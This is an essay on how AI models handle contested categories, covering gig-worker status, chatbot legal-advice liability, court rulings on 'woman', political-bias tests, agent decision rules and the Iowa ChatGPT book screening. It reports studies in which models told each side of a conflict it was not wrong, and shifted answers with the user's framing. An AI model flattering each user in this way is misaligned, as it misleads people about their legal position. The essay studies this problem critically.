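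No published test appears to put one set of employment facts to a model from both sides. The nearest evidence comes from *ELEPHANT*, in which Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) described personal conflicts to models from each person's side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told each person that they were not in the wrong. A legal question leaves less room for this, because a statute limits what a model can plausibly say. But Purushothama and colleagues found that models' answers to insurance questions swung when the questions were reworded, so a legal setting does not remove the problem.

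People have the same bias. George Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) gave pairs of volunteers the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to predict the judge's award. Those playing the injured plaintiff predicted about $14,500 more than those playing the defendant, even though they could earn money for accuracy. A person with a lawyer usually meets the other side's lawyer eventually, but someone who consults only a chatbot may not hear the opposing case until it is too late to settle.

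A direct test would give a model Tomas's facts three times, as a question from the courier, from the company and from a law student with no stake in the result. The difference

P(employee | courier asks) − P(employee | company asks)

should be close to zero, and the student's answer would show which side had moved the model. The advice could properly differ, since Tomas needs to know how to bring a claim and Pannier how to answer one. The test should include settled cases as well as open ones.

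In real conversations, the two sides also choose different facts to present. Tomas will mention that Pannier can suspend him, and Pannier will mention that he picks his own hours. A model can reason fairly from each account and still reach opposite conclusions. It can protect both users by asking about the facts the other side would raise, or by saying how those facts would change its answer. If Pannier openly asks for the best argument that its couriers are contractors, the model can write one, as long as it doesn't present the argument as a neutral estimate.

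Cutting flattery is not a full remedy, because a reply without compliments can still present the law as more favourable to the person asking than it is. On 29 October 2026, for example, OpenAI updated the GPT-6 model for free ChatGPT users to make it more concise and less flattering, according to Releasebot, but such a change does not ensure that the model describes the law accurately.

### Law and lawsuits over chatbot advice

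Every American state requires a licence to practise law, though the states define legal practice differently. Many distinguish legal information, such as what a statute provides, from legal advice, which applies the law to someone's circumstances. A developer worried about this distinction has an incentive to keep answers general. The good reply to Nadia applies the law to her white paper, which makes it useful to her but risky for the developer.

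In January 1999 a federal court in Texas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, as unauthorised practice of law. Within months the state legislature changed the law to exempt such products if they carried a clear statement that they were no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A general disclaimer may therefore serve a legal purpose even when it gives the user no useful information.

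The US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, issued in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The case gives companies a reason to advertise less boldly, but not to make their AI systems' answers vague.

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman who tried to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. As introduced in 2025, New York Senate bill S7263 would make chatbot operators liable for substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, and telling users that they were talking to a machine would not alone prevent liability. A rule like that would discourage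 tailored answers, since even a good disclaimer would not protect the company.

Companies can also be liable for wrong answers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known to trust one page over another. This kind of liability gives companies a reason to be accurate, and an answer that includes its date and says what is uncertain is easier to defend than an unqualified "yes".

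The pressure depends on the country. In England and Wales, general legal advice does not require authorisation, though certain activities, such as conducting litigation, do. In 2025, the solicitors' regulator there approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help recover small debts. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, and its system may not propose case law, where invented citations are a particular risk.

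It is hard to show that these rules have made models vaguer, and most of the visible changes have been toward fewer caveats. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats. In medicine, Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that the share of models' answers containing a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Users dislike hedging, and that seems to have influenced developers more than the fear of lawsuits. Neither change shows that answers became more precise about what is disputed, since a model with fewer caveats may simply sound more certain.

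### People who cannot pay a lawyer

A vague reply is only an inconvenience to Nadia, who can call a lawyer, but Tomas may have nobody to call. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Without a chatbot, most of them would have to search the web or guess.

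Errors are also more dangerous when the user has no lawyer to catch them. In 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's official business chatbot was telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. A worker who got the same answer and had no adviser might never have claimed the money back.

Inyoung Cheong and colleagues (2024) discussed such cases with 20 legal experts. The experts generally preferred that models help people work out the right questions and find relevant information, and not give opinions on what they should do. Lawyers have a financial interest in keeping advice to themselves, but they also know how often clients leave out the fact that decides the case. Their preference allows for most of the five-part statement. They would resist the first part, the best current answer, which may be the most valuable part for Tomas because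 it lets him judge whether a claim is worth a day's lost pay.

American courts have not made it easy for people to fill the gap instead. In 2022 a federal judge let the non-profit Upsolve use trained volunteers without law licences to advise New Yorkers sued over debts. An appeals court set that order aside in September 2025 and told the judge to apply a test more favourable to the state.

A blanket policy of vagueness therefore does the most harm to the people licensing rules are meant to protect. A calibrated answer will sometimes be wrong, so the model should tell Tomas how likely that is and what he could lose. It should also refer him to help he can afford. Telling him to consult an employment lawyer is of little use, but he could take his contract and payment records to a state labour agency, which investigates wage claims for free, or to a legal aid office or a union. The model should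 mention that claims have time limits and help him find the one that applies.

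## Disputed social categories

A court could decide whether Tomas is an employee, and its ruling would bind both him and Pannier. No court or agency has the same power to settle what "democracy", "art", "family" or "woman" means at home, in politics or in scholarship. A court can decide what such a word means in a particular statute, but people who disagree may keep using the word as before.

With disputed social categories, unlike legal ones, a model has no binding position to report, no pending appeal to show that a challenge is ongoing, and no future ruling to forecast. Even saying "nobody has decided this yet" would mislead, because it suggests that somebody will. The model can still work out what the people in the dispute disagree about.

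### Why some words stay in dispute

The philosopher W. B. Gallie described the most persistent cases in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). People who use an essentially contested concept will always disagree about its proper use, and this disagreement is part of using it. Such a concept is usually a term of praise for something complex, and people rank the parts differently. In Gallie's example of democracy, one person may care most about the majority's power to remove a government, another about equal access to office, and a third about citizens' continuous participation in politics. All three can appeal to the same historical struggles. Unlike disputes that result from open texture, which concern cases nobody foresaw, theirs could be about a country they have all known for decades.

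Some uses of the word "democracy" are indefensible even on Gallie's account. A hereditary dictatorship that calls itself a democratic republic fails on all three rankings, so a model would create false balance by describing that claim as contested.

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) explain how two people can agree on every fact and still disagree. Some American lists of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century included Secretariat, a racehorse. Two sports fans may agree about how fast Secretariat ran and still argue over whether a horse can be an athlete. Plunkett and Sundell would say that the fans are negotiating how to use the word "athlete", which matters because being called one is a kind of honour. Critics reply that the fans would insist they were discussing athletes, not vocabulary. Plunkett and Sundell answer that people can negotiate over a word without realising it.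 If they are right, a model might help by asking what the list is for, since more racing statistics will not help.

Sally Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000) seeks a definition of "woman" that would help people fight injustice. Roughly, she proposed that a woman is someone whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. A perfectly just society would contain no women under this definition, and Haslanger accepted that. Katharine Jenkins (2016) objected that the definition leaves out trans women whom others do not see as female. Alex Byrne (2020) defended the view that women are adult human females. A definition chosen for a purpose will persuade only people who share that purpose, so a model that uses one should state the purpose.

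### "Woman" in the Equality Act

The UK Supreme Court's *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025) shows the limits of a court's power over such a word. A 2018 Scottish statute set a target for women to make up half the non-executive members of public boards. The Scottish government's guidance counted trans women as women if they held a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal gender. For Women Scotland, a feminist campaign group, argued that only biological women should count.

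The answer depended on two acts of the UK Parliament. Under the Gender Recognition Act 2004, a certificate changes a person's gender "for all purposes", unless legislation provides otherwise. The Equality Act 2010, the main law against discrimination, defines a woman only as "a female of any age". The Scottish government argued that a certificate therefore changed a person's sex under the Equality Act. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the public body that enforces the act, agreed, and so did two Scottish courts.

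In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that "sex", "woman" and "man" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex, meaning a person's sex at birth. The judges reasoned that Parliament had used the words in that sense in 1975, that nothing suggested a change in 2010, and that the sections on pregnancy made sense only on that reading. They also reasoned that if certificates counted, employers would owe different duties to two groups of trans people whom they could not tell apart, since employers may not ask who has a certificate. The court rejected the Scottish appeal court's suggestion that "woman" could mean one thing in the pregnancy sections and another elsewhere, because people need to be able to understand the act to follow it.

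The judges wrote that it was not their role to settle the public argument about sex and gender, or to define "woman" outside the Equality Act. A certificate still changes a person's legal sex wherever the 2004 rule applies, so the same person can be legally a woman for one purpose but a man under the Equality Act.

The court also left trans people protected from discrimination. It gave the example of a trans woman who does best in a job interview but loses the job to a man because the manager thinks she is a biological woman. She can claim sex discrimination because the law covers perceived sex. If an employer rejects someone for being trans, that person can claim on a separate ground, gender reassignment.

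The ruling directly changed the legal position of few people, since only 8,464 had ever obtained a certificate by June 2024. Its practical effect was wider because, according to the House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* (2026), the EHRC had told single-sex services in guidance from 2011 to treat trans people based on the gender in which they presented, with or without a certificate.

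### Guidance and lawsuits since the ruling

The EHRC issued interim guidance soon after the judgment. The Good Law Project, a campaigning legal group, challenged it together with three individuals, but the High Court dismissed the challenge in February 2026. Accounts of the result differed widely. Foran, a law professor at Oxford, wrote that the judge had upheld the guidance in full and that employers must provide either single-user toilets or shared ones separated by biological sex. The Good Law Project's *High Court rules on lawfulness of the EHRC's interim guidance* (2026) said that services may lawfully let trans women use women's facilities. Both statements could be accurate, because the first is about workplaces and the second is about services open to the public.

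The Good Law Project's *EHRC guidance* (2026) reports that in October the Court of Appeal granted the three individuals a hearing on whether they may appeal. The court wanted the hearing held before the end of the year if practicable.

A fuller EHRC code for services came into force on 5 August 2026. Under the code, only people of the same biological sex should use a single-sex facility, such as a changing room or a rape crisis centre, according to Scottish Legal News' *EHRC code on single-sex spaces comes into force across Britain*. The code also warns that making a trans person use the facilities for their biological sex could sometimes be discriminatory, and suggests gender-neutral alternatives. Maya Forstater of the campaign group Sex Matters called the law clear and the code practical. Alexandra Parmar-Yee of the Trans+ Solidarity Alliance said the code would shut trans people out of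 services they need.

The code has less legal authority than the statute and the judgment. It makes no new law, according to Business Wales' *Services Code of Practice comes into force*, but Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom updated EHRC services code now in effect* (2026) states that courts must consider any part that seems relevant. The code doesn't apply to employment or education, and Northern Ireland has its own equality legislation.

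The code generally requires a women's service that admits trans women to be open to everyone. The reasoning is that a service which admits some people who are male under the act is no longer single-sex, so it has no clear ground for turning other men away. A sexual violence support service in Leeds and two trans women are challenging this in court, according to the Good Law Project's *'Forced to live my life in fear'* (2026). The service says that it has always admitted trans women without serious problems, and that the code would force it either to exclude them or to stop being a women's service. Some English councils have said they will resist the code, and Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that campaigners have begun legal action to enforce it.

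A model answering a British user on 5 December 2026 would therefore have to separate several questions.

| Question | Position in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| Does a certificate make someone a woman under the Equality Act? | No. The Supreme Court has settled this. |
| Does the act still protect trans people from discrimination? | Yes. |
| May an employer let trans women use shared women's toilets? | The High Court upheld guidance against it in February, and the claimants are seeking permission to appeal. |
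| May a women's service admit trans women without admitting everyone? | The EHRC considers this very likely to be unlawful, and a challenge is pending. |

### A different category in Australia

Australian law produced a different result in a case about Giggle, an app that its founder, Sall Grover, intended as a women-only space. Users submitted a selfie, and software checked whether the face was a woman's. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman whose updated Queensland birth certificate records her sex as female, passed this check in 2021. Someone at the company, probably Grover, later looked at her photograph and blocked her account.

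In May 2026, three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia held in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* that excluding Tickle from the Giggle app was direct discrimination on the ground of gender identity, and they awarded her A$20,000. Sall Grover, the app's founder, had argued that the app was a lawful measure to promote equality between men and women. In September, the country's highest court declined to hear a further appeal (Watson, 2026, *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*).

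The Australian claim was about gender identity, a ground that parliament added to the Sex Discrimination Act in 2013, so the ruling was not simply the opposite of the British one on the word "woman". Justice Perry, who wrote the leading reasons, found it unnecessary to decide whether "women" in the provision Grover relied on means women at birth. She also noted that nobody had argued the act's general exemptions, such as the one for services that only one sex can use. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), organisations can still set up refuges for women, and sports can sometimes exclude people by sex or gender identity. The owner of a women's gym in Melbourne would need an answer that covers those exceptions, and the British judgment would be of little use to her.

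### Two errors a model can make

A model can mistakenly treat the British ruling as settling what "woman" means in every context. Suppose a philosophy student in Leeds asks, "Are trans women women?" and the model replies, "No, the Supreme Court has ruled on this." The court expressly declined to answer the student's question. The student needs to hear the competing accounts of what the word means and what people on each side think depends on it.

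The opposite error is to ignore the ruling when it applies. If the secretary of a Scottish public board asks whether a trans woman with a certificate counts towards the 50% target, "Yes, trans women are women" is a wrong answer about the law, even if the developer sincerely believes it. The model should say the appointment does not count, and it can add that the judges did not want to discourage boards from appointing trans people.

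The model can avoid both errors by determining what the answer will be used for. If this is unclear, it can give the legal position in one sentence, name the relevant act, and note that the wider question is still disputed.

### Choosing the words

A model that understands the dispute over whether trans women are women still has to choose words for them, and the words each side uses imply an answer. For Women Scotland's leaflet on its victory (2025) refers to "men who identify as women (transwomen)". Equality Australia's *Giggle v Tickle* (2026) describes Tickle as "a woman who was assigned male at birth", while *Australian court dismisses appeal to uphold biological reality* (2026), from the Christian legal group ADF International, uses "he".

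A model can attribute each term to the side that uses it, as the BBC does when it reports that a government has called a group "terrorist", so that readers know whose word it is. But the model has to decide which sides are worth quoting, and a trans person who asks about a pension may have to read an irrelevant description that they find insulting. Attribution also doesn't settle which term the model should use when it isn't quoting anyone.

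A neutral description would solve that problem, but there may be no short neutral term. The UK judges tried to find one by taking "trans woman" from the written case of the Scottish government, which lost. Some campaigners on the winning side object to that phrase because it contains the word "woman", and many trans people object to the judges' other main term, "biological man". Perry used "cisgender" for people whose gender identity matches their registered sex and said she meant it purely descriptively, but Grover rejects the word as illegitimate.

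Some descriptions are less disputed than others. "A person whose birth certificate first recorded male and who now has a female gender recognition certificate" refers only to documents, and people on both sides can accept it as true. It is too long to repeat in every sentence, so the model could give it once and then use a shorter term. The choice of facts can still favour a side, since readers will disagree about which document matters more.

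Using the user's own terms is simple and usually polite, especially when people are describing themselves. But a model that adopts a user's terms may also adopt the conclusion they imply. If one person asks about "men in women's toilets" and another about "trans women's access to toilets", a model that adopts each framing could give them different accounts of the same code. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that shared meaning could break down, with different groups getting systematically different readings of the same term. A model can reduce this risk by using the user's words while keeping the facts, the law and the opposing arguments the same for everyone.

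The remaining option is for the model to state its own view. This is at least transparent, and a user who asks which argument is better may find a refusal evasive. But if Plunkett and Sundell are right, there may be no underlying fact for the model to report, and its view would be closer to a preference about how people should use the word. As with legal categories, stating that view would also shift power over the word's use to the model's developer.

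The right approach depends on the context. When explaining a statute, a model should use the court's terms and say how the court defined them. In a conversation about someone's own life, it should normally use that person's words for themselves. When the discussion is about the word itself, it should start from a description both sides can accept and attribute more loaded terms to the people who use them. It should give a firm verdict only when no reasonable interpretation of the word supports the other side.

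### Developers' rules and tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on even-handedness. OpenAI uses political debate to explain why its Model Spec includes default instructions, since a model could in theory balance neutrality against a user's freedom to explore ideas by reasoning from general principles, but would then be harder to predict. Under the October 2025 version, models should take an objective point of view by default, describe significant views fairly and at their strongest, and give more weight to those with better evidence. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Claude should also be able to argue for a position in terms its holders would recognise and endorse. Anthropic adds that none of this excuses false balance.

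OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from several political angles, some neutral and some emotionally charged. Another model scores each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- declining to engage without a good reason.

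OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal prompts pulled the answers furthest from objectivity.

Anthropic released its own test the next month. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as arguing for the Democratic or the Republican approach to healthcare. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Those models are now more than a year old.

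Paired prompts are a good way to detect double standards because grading them doesn't require knowing which side is right. For the same reason, they can miss errors that appear in both answers. If a model's answers to a supporter and an opponent of the British ruling both described the meaning of "woman" in the Equality Act as still open, the model would look even-handed, but both answers would be wrong. Both tests also rely on models as graders, which may overlook the same things as the models they grade. A fuller test would include questions with a settled legal answer and a check of whether people on each side accept the model's account of their view.

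President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) sets two principles for language models that the US government buys, but does not govern what companies sell to the public. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to collect documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies from sellers.

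Supporters say that taxpayers should not pay for models that distort facts to suit an ideology. Critics point out that the order's examples of ideology, including critical race theory and "transgenderism", are all associated with the left. An earlier order, from January 2025, told federal agencies to treat sex as an unchangeable biological classification. People who regard that as plain fact see no conflict with neutrality, while those who disagree object that the government has taken a side in the dispute and is also setting the standard of neutrality for AI models. A company selling to both the US and Australian governments could struggle to satisfy both with one default vocabulary.

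### When the AI system is the thing classified

Some disputed categories concern AI systems themselves. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026. People can still own copyright in what they contribute to a work made with AI. Courts in the United States and Britain have also held that only a human can be named as an inventor on a patent.

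The law is less settled on whether an AI system is a product. A new EU directive on liability for defective products expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025, a US federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule.

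No country treats an AI system as a legal person, and Idaho and Utah forbid it by statute. Legal personhood does not require a mind, since companies are legal persons and New Zealand made the Whanganui River one in 2017. Statutes cannot settle the separate dispute over whether an AI system could be a person in the moral sense.

A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its cases. A model asked whether AI systems should be legal persons can't usefully hand the question to another model, because any other model would have the same connection to it. It is uncertain whether a model has interests, but its developer does. For instance, the developer may have to pay for harm a chatbot causes if the law treats the chatbot as a product.

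That interest should not change what a model reports about the law, because the ruling in *Thaler* is the same whoever describes it. On open questions, the model should mention its developer's interest and point to sources that the user can check. Developers could also test for a double standard by asking the model the same questions about AI systems, companies and rivers. If it says that an AI must be conscious to be a legal person but a river need not be, it should explain the difference. The model could also be biased against AI systems, since a developer might train it to play down its own claims, or it might argue against itself to seem impartial.

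## Acting when the category is unresolved

A chatbot can tell Tomas that his status is uncertain and stop there. An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, often can't. Waiting is sometimes its best choice, but waiting also has consequences. Payroll software has a field for "employee" or "contractor". If the agent leaves it blank, Tomas either goes unpaid or is paid with no tax withheld, as a contractor would be. An agent that postpones listing a doubtful token on an exchange keeps it off the market, as it might if the token were a security. While a screening agent puts off classifying a library book, the book is either available on the shelf or stored in a box.

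### Weighing the two errors

Let *p* be the chance that the category applies, *A* the loss from wrongly treating the case as outside it, and *B* the loss from wrongly treating it as inside. The expected loss is *pA* for treating the case as outside and (1 − *p*)*B* for treating it as inside. Treating it as inside therefore has the lower expected loss when

p > B/(A + B).

Suppose the agent that runs Pannier's American payroll has to classify Tomas under the federal minimum wage law, and his status is uncertain. If Pannier treats him as a contractor and a court later disagrees, it will lose $40,000 in back pay, penalties and legal fees. If it treats him as an employee when he isn't one, it will spend $10,000 on wages and paperwork that the law doesn't require. With these invented figures, the threshold above which treating him as an employee has the lower expected loss is 10,000/50,000, or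 0.2. The agent estimates a 0.3 chance that a court would call him an employee.

| Treatment | Chance of being wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 0.3 | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| Employee | 0.7 | $10,000 | $7,000 |

The agent should pay Tomas as an employee, even though he probably isn't one, because wrongly paying him as a contractor would cost four times as much as wrongly paying him as an employee. But it should keep its estimate separate from its action. If Tomas asks, the agent should tell him that he is probably a contractor under this law and that Pannier pays him as an employee as a precaution. Otherwise, he or a later reader of the payroll file could mistake the precaution for a legal finding.

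### Asking a person

Suppose asking a manager costs $500 in time and delay. If the doubt is about a fact, such as whether Pannier suspends couriers who refuse jobs, the manager may know the answer. If her answer settled the courier's status, the expected loss would fall from $7,000 to $500.

If the facts are clear and no court has decided the point, the manager can't give the agent a right answer. She may agree that *p* is 0.3 and choose the same treatment, in which case asking has raised the expected loss to $7,500. The agent should still ask, because the choice is hers. Pannier gave the agent the job of running payroll, not the power to decide how much legal risk the company takes or how it treats its couriers. The manager can also do things the agent can't, such as rewriting the couriers' terms so their status is no longer in doubt.

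The agent should therefore tell her that the law is unsettled, give the likely cost of each treatment, and ask which one she wants. It should not ask "Is Tomas an employee?", because that suggests she could look up the answer. If 5,000 couriers work on the same terms, the agent should ask once for all of them, because asking about each one separately would cost $2.5 million.

AI models often decide cases when they lack a necessary fact. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI platforms on claims for unemployment benefit, using the statutes and training materials that Colorado gives its staff. When a claim lacked a fact needed for a decision, the platforms withheld judgment only 15% of the time on average. More elaborate prompts raised this rate but also made the models withhold decisions on clear cases. Another method had the system list what the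 law requires, check each requirement against the facts, and decide only if nothing was missing. This worked better, with an overall accuracy of 89%.

In one example from Afane and colleagues, a worker quits after his employer cuts his pay from $35 to $25 an hour. Under the Colorado guidance, he must have objected to the cut, and the cut must have been "unreasonable". A checklist can reveal that nobody recorded whether he objected, and a phone call can fill that gap. More facts also help officials judge whether the cut was "unreasonable", but two officials with the whole file may still disagree. Afane and colleagues designed their test for missing facts and treat unclear rules as a separate problem, so the 89% does not show that a checklist would handle a contested category.

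### When the arithmetic misleads

The calculation for Tomas depends on the estimate of *p*, which is often little more than a guess when the question is open. If the agent can only place *p* between 0.1 and 0.4, the threshold of 0.2 falls inside that range and the rule doesn't settle which label to use. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, all of it is above the threshold, so the agent can act without a more exact estimate. The losses are uncertain too. Halving *A* to $20,000 raises the threshold to one third, which makes the contractor label the cheaper choice at *p* = 0.3.

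The losses also fall on different people. If only one misclassified courier in ten ever sues, Pannier could enter *A* as $4,000, which raises the threshold to about 0.71, and the agent would treat nearly every doubtful courier as a contractor. But much of the missing $36,000 is wages that couriers earned and never received. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer scientists have developed good ideas about making an agent do what its principal wants, but have thought much less about loyalty and third parties, both central to the law of agency. A payroll agent that counts only Pannier's losses also neglects third parties. *A* should include Tomas's full loss, even if he is unlikely to sue.

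A company's caution can also harm the worker. Pannier might respond to the risk by putting Tomas on fixed shifts, forbidding him to work for rivals or closing his account. An exchange that removes a doubtful token protects itself but leaves the token's owners with fewer places to sell it. Calling a choice "the safe option" doesn't make clear who it is safe for, so an agent should name the people who gain and lose from each choice.

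### Choosing steps that can be undone

There are often more than two options. Pannier could keep the contractor label for now, record Tomas's hours, and top up his pay whenever it falls below the minimum wage. Suppose this costs $2,000 whatever a court decides, and cuts the loss from a wrong contractor label to $12,000. The expected loss is $2,000 + 0.3 × $12,000 = $5,600, which is lower than for simply choosing either label. Tomas gets most of the disputed money now, and the record of his hours makes the rest easier to work out later.

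Some mistakes are much harder to reverse than others. An exchange that delays listing a token can still list it next month, but it can't easily recover tokens that thousands of people have already bought. A company can correct a tax form more easily than it can undo a dismissal. When the probabilities are poorly known, an agent should prefer the step that leaves more options open, and should need a person's approval before taking a step that rules them out.

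Even a reversible step can do lasting harm if nobody reverses it in time. A school can put a book back on the shelf after two years, but some of the students who would have read it will have left.

### Library books in Iowa

From July 2023, Iowa's Senate File 496 barred school libraries from holding books with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act", though the state would not enforce penalties until January 2024. Pendharkar (2023) reported in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* that the schools in Mason City had received no guidance from the state and did not think they had time to read every book before term began.

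The district screened about 50 books, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it as screening its entire catalogue. To choose them, administrators combined several lists of commonly challenged books and kept the titles that the school libraries owned and that people had challenged over sexual content. For each title, they asked ChatGPT whether the book contained a description of a sex act. The question used the law's phrase, but as reported it included neither the book's text nor the Iowa code's definition of a sex act.

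ChatGPT answered yes for 19 books. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent, wrote in the New York Times that each answer was a "Yes, but", followed by a note about the scene's literary value or context. The administrators dropped the notes because the law made no exception for literary value. They then checked the 19 titles against review websites and read several of the books. ChatGPT had been wrong about three, including *Friday Night Lights*, whose removal the district reversed after The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported it. The other 16 stayed off the shelves.

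Dropping the notes on literary value mattered little under this law, but losing any indication of which books were close calls mattered more. A novel can refer to sex without describing it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention the Bible as a typical borderline text. In a column of yeses and noes, such a book looks the same as an obvious case. The district also bypassed its own review committee. The superintendent said, correctly, that the committee could not have saved a book that the law banned, but it could have considered whether a passage amounted to a description.

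Exman also describes checking only the books that ChatGPT flagged, not the 30 or so that it cleared. She argues that ChatGPT helped the district keep those books. Some other districts told teachers to remove any book they had not read, which supports her argument. But a crude screen can be better than removing every unread book and still be a poor way to settle doubtful cases.

The result depended heavily on the question. When Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) asked about "explicit or sexual scenes" instead, ChatGPT put only four of the 19 books in its explicit category. Because the district had asked a different question, the gap does not prove that ChatGPT was inconsistent. However, ChatGPT did contradict itself about *The Kite Runner*, finding little or no explicit sexual content in one answer and a description of a sexual assault in another.

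Because penalties were delayed, for several months a teacher was unlikely to be disciplined if the district wrongly kept a book. The district could have used that time to have people read the 19 books before removing any. But the law already applied, and Exman wanted to show a good-faith effort to comply. She told Popular Science that the aim was "a defensible process". The district did at least store the books while it awaited guidance, which made the three mistakes easy to correct.

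### Records and review

The legal position in Iowa kept changing after the district made its list. In November 2023 the state proposed rules under which a book could mention a sex act without breaking the law (Iowa Public Radio, 2023). The next month a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban on library books (Iowa Public Radio, 2026). Appeal rulings in 2026 let the law take effect, and in September the Iowa Department of Education proposed requiring anyone who complains about a book to identify the title, the page and the content (*Notice of Intended Action*, 2026). The department's rules now include the exception for a mere mention.

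A record that says only "removed: ChatGPT answered yes" would have been of little use at any of these points. If it had named the page, the passage and the reason for doubt, a librarian could have applied each new rule in a few minutes. For any contested category, an agent should record:

- the category, the law and the purpose of the classification
- the reading it used and the main alternative
- the facts and sources it relied on, with their dates
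- who approved the choice, and whether it was a finding or a precaution
- the events that should reopen it, such as an appeal ruling or a new rule.

Heydari and Leowald set a similar standard for legal AI systems. A reviewer should be able to see which rule the system applied to which facts, and where it made a judgment that someone might contest. For Tomas, the record would mark the step from "Pannier sets the fee" to "Pannier controls his work", because lawyers would dispute that step, not the fee.

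A model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer, so the most valuable parts of the record are the sources and facts, which a person can check. A company may prefer a vague record, because a frank note that Tomas has a 30% chance of being an employee could help his lawyer. That is a good reason for regulators to require frank records instead of leaving the matter to each company.

If a court rules that couriers on Pannier's terms are employees, the agent should also use the record to find everyone it classified under the old reading, including people who have since left, and tell the manager what the company may owe them.

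### The Interactive Tax Assistant

The US tax agency, the IRS, has an online tool called the Interactive Tax Assistant. It asks a fixed series of questions and gives an answer based on the user's replies, without using a language model. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied automated guidance across the federal government from 2019 to 2023 and reported the results in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025). "Simplexity" is their word for presenting complicated or ambiguous law as if it were simple.

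Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, goes through several of their examples.

| User | What goes in | What comes out | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new employee planning a business degree | "Yes", her job was already established when she began studying | An answer suggesting that she can deduct the cost, then a note that employees no longer can | The note overrides the answer, and "already established" is a difficult legal question |
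| A student with a swimming scholarship | "All" of it was payment for services she had to perform | She must count it as income | The law may allow her to exclude it |
| Someone paying for a home health aide | The expense | No medical deduction | Unusual circumstances that arguably allow one |

The first two users in effect decide the disputed point themselves. The swimmer's award letter required her to stay eligible for competitions and perhaps to appear at fundraising events. Whether these conditions make the scholarship a payment for services is a legal question, but the tool presents it as a factual one. An agent in the same position should ask what the letter requires and then say that the classification is doubtful.

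People who rely on the tool have little protection. If the employee claims the deduction, the IRS can refuse it and may add a penalty, although her reliance on the tool could help show that she acted in good faith. If the swimmer pays too much and finds out late, she gets no extra time to correct her return. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS accepts wrong answers for a few people so that the tool can be right for most. The average loss may then be small, but the losses fall on people with unusual circumstances. Cauble thinks that people without good advisers are more likely to follow the tool. Procedurally Taxing, a tax law blog, reports that Blank and Osofsky also worry that people may trust the tool more than a leaflet because its answers look tailored to them.

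These taxpayers are hypothetical. Their cases show how the tool can mislead someone, not how many people it has misled.

The IRS also lets a taxpayer put a doubtful case to a person by requesting a letter ruling. She describes all the facts, sets out the law and pays a fee. If the agency agrees with her reading, she can generally rely on the ruling, provided she disclosed everything and carries out the transaction as described. Asking about an open question should work this way, with someone in authority making a choice that the agency stands by. But a student with a swimming scholarship would probably struggle to pay the fee and prepare a legal argument.

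### Obeying the law when it is unclear

A payroll agent may also have a principal who does not want to follow the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them, at least where the stakes are high. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They worry most about governments, because immunity rules often make it hard to hold officials accountable afterwards.

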